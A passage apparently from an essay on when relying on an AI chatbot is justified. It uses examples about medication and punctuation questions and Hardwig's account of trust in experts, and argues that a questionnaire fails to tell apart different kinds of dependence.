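The fourth condition is the most likely to help Nora. If she once had a stomach ulcer and didn't mention it to the chatbot, she has a good reason to doubt its answer about ibuprofen, even if she knows no pharmacology. The second and third are harder for her to apply, because she rarely discovers errors and would have to consult someone else to learn about a disagreement.

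Depending on a chatbot for one kind of question can also be reasonable. It is for Sam's punctuation questions, because the chatbot is nearly always right, he would notice most mistakes, and the rest do little harm. *AutoAnalysis* offers some support for dividing work this way. It found that people and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this. The user also has to notice when a question is of a different kind. If a comma could change what a contract means, for example, Sam should ask a lawyer.

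Depending on a chatbot for everything is much harder to justify. Even if it were right 99% of the time on every subject, someone who asked it 20 questions a day would act on about 73 wrong answers a year. Real chatbots are also much less reliable on some subjects than on others. Hardwig's argument doesn't extend this far, because his layperson depends on many experts and can ask some of them about the others. For example, she can ask her doctor which cardiologist to see. Someone who depends on one chatbot for everything has no other source to ask whether she should believe it.

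A user who agrees that she could depend on chatbots completely may have any of these cases in mind, and the questionnaire has no item that distinguishes them.
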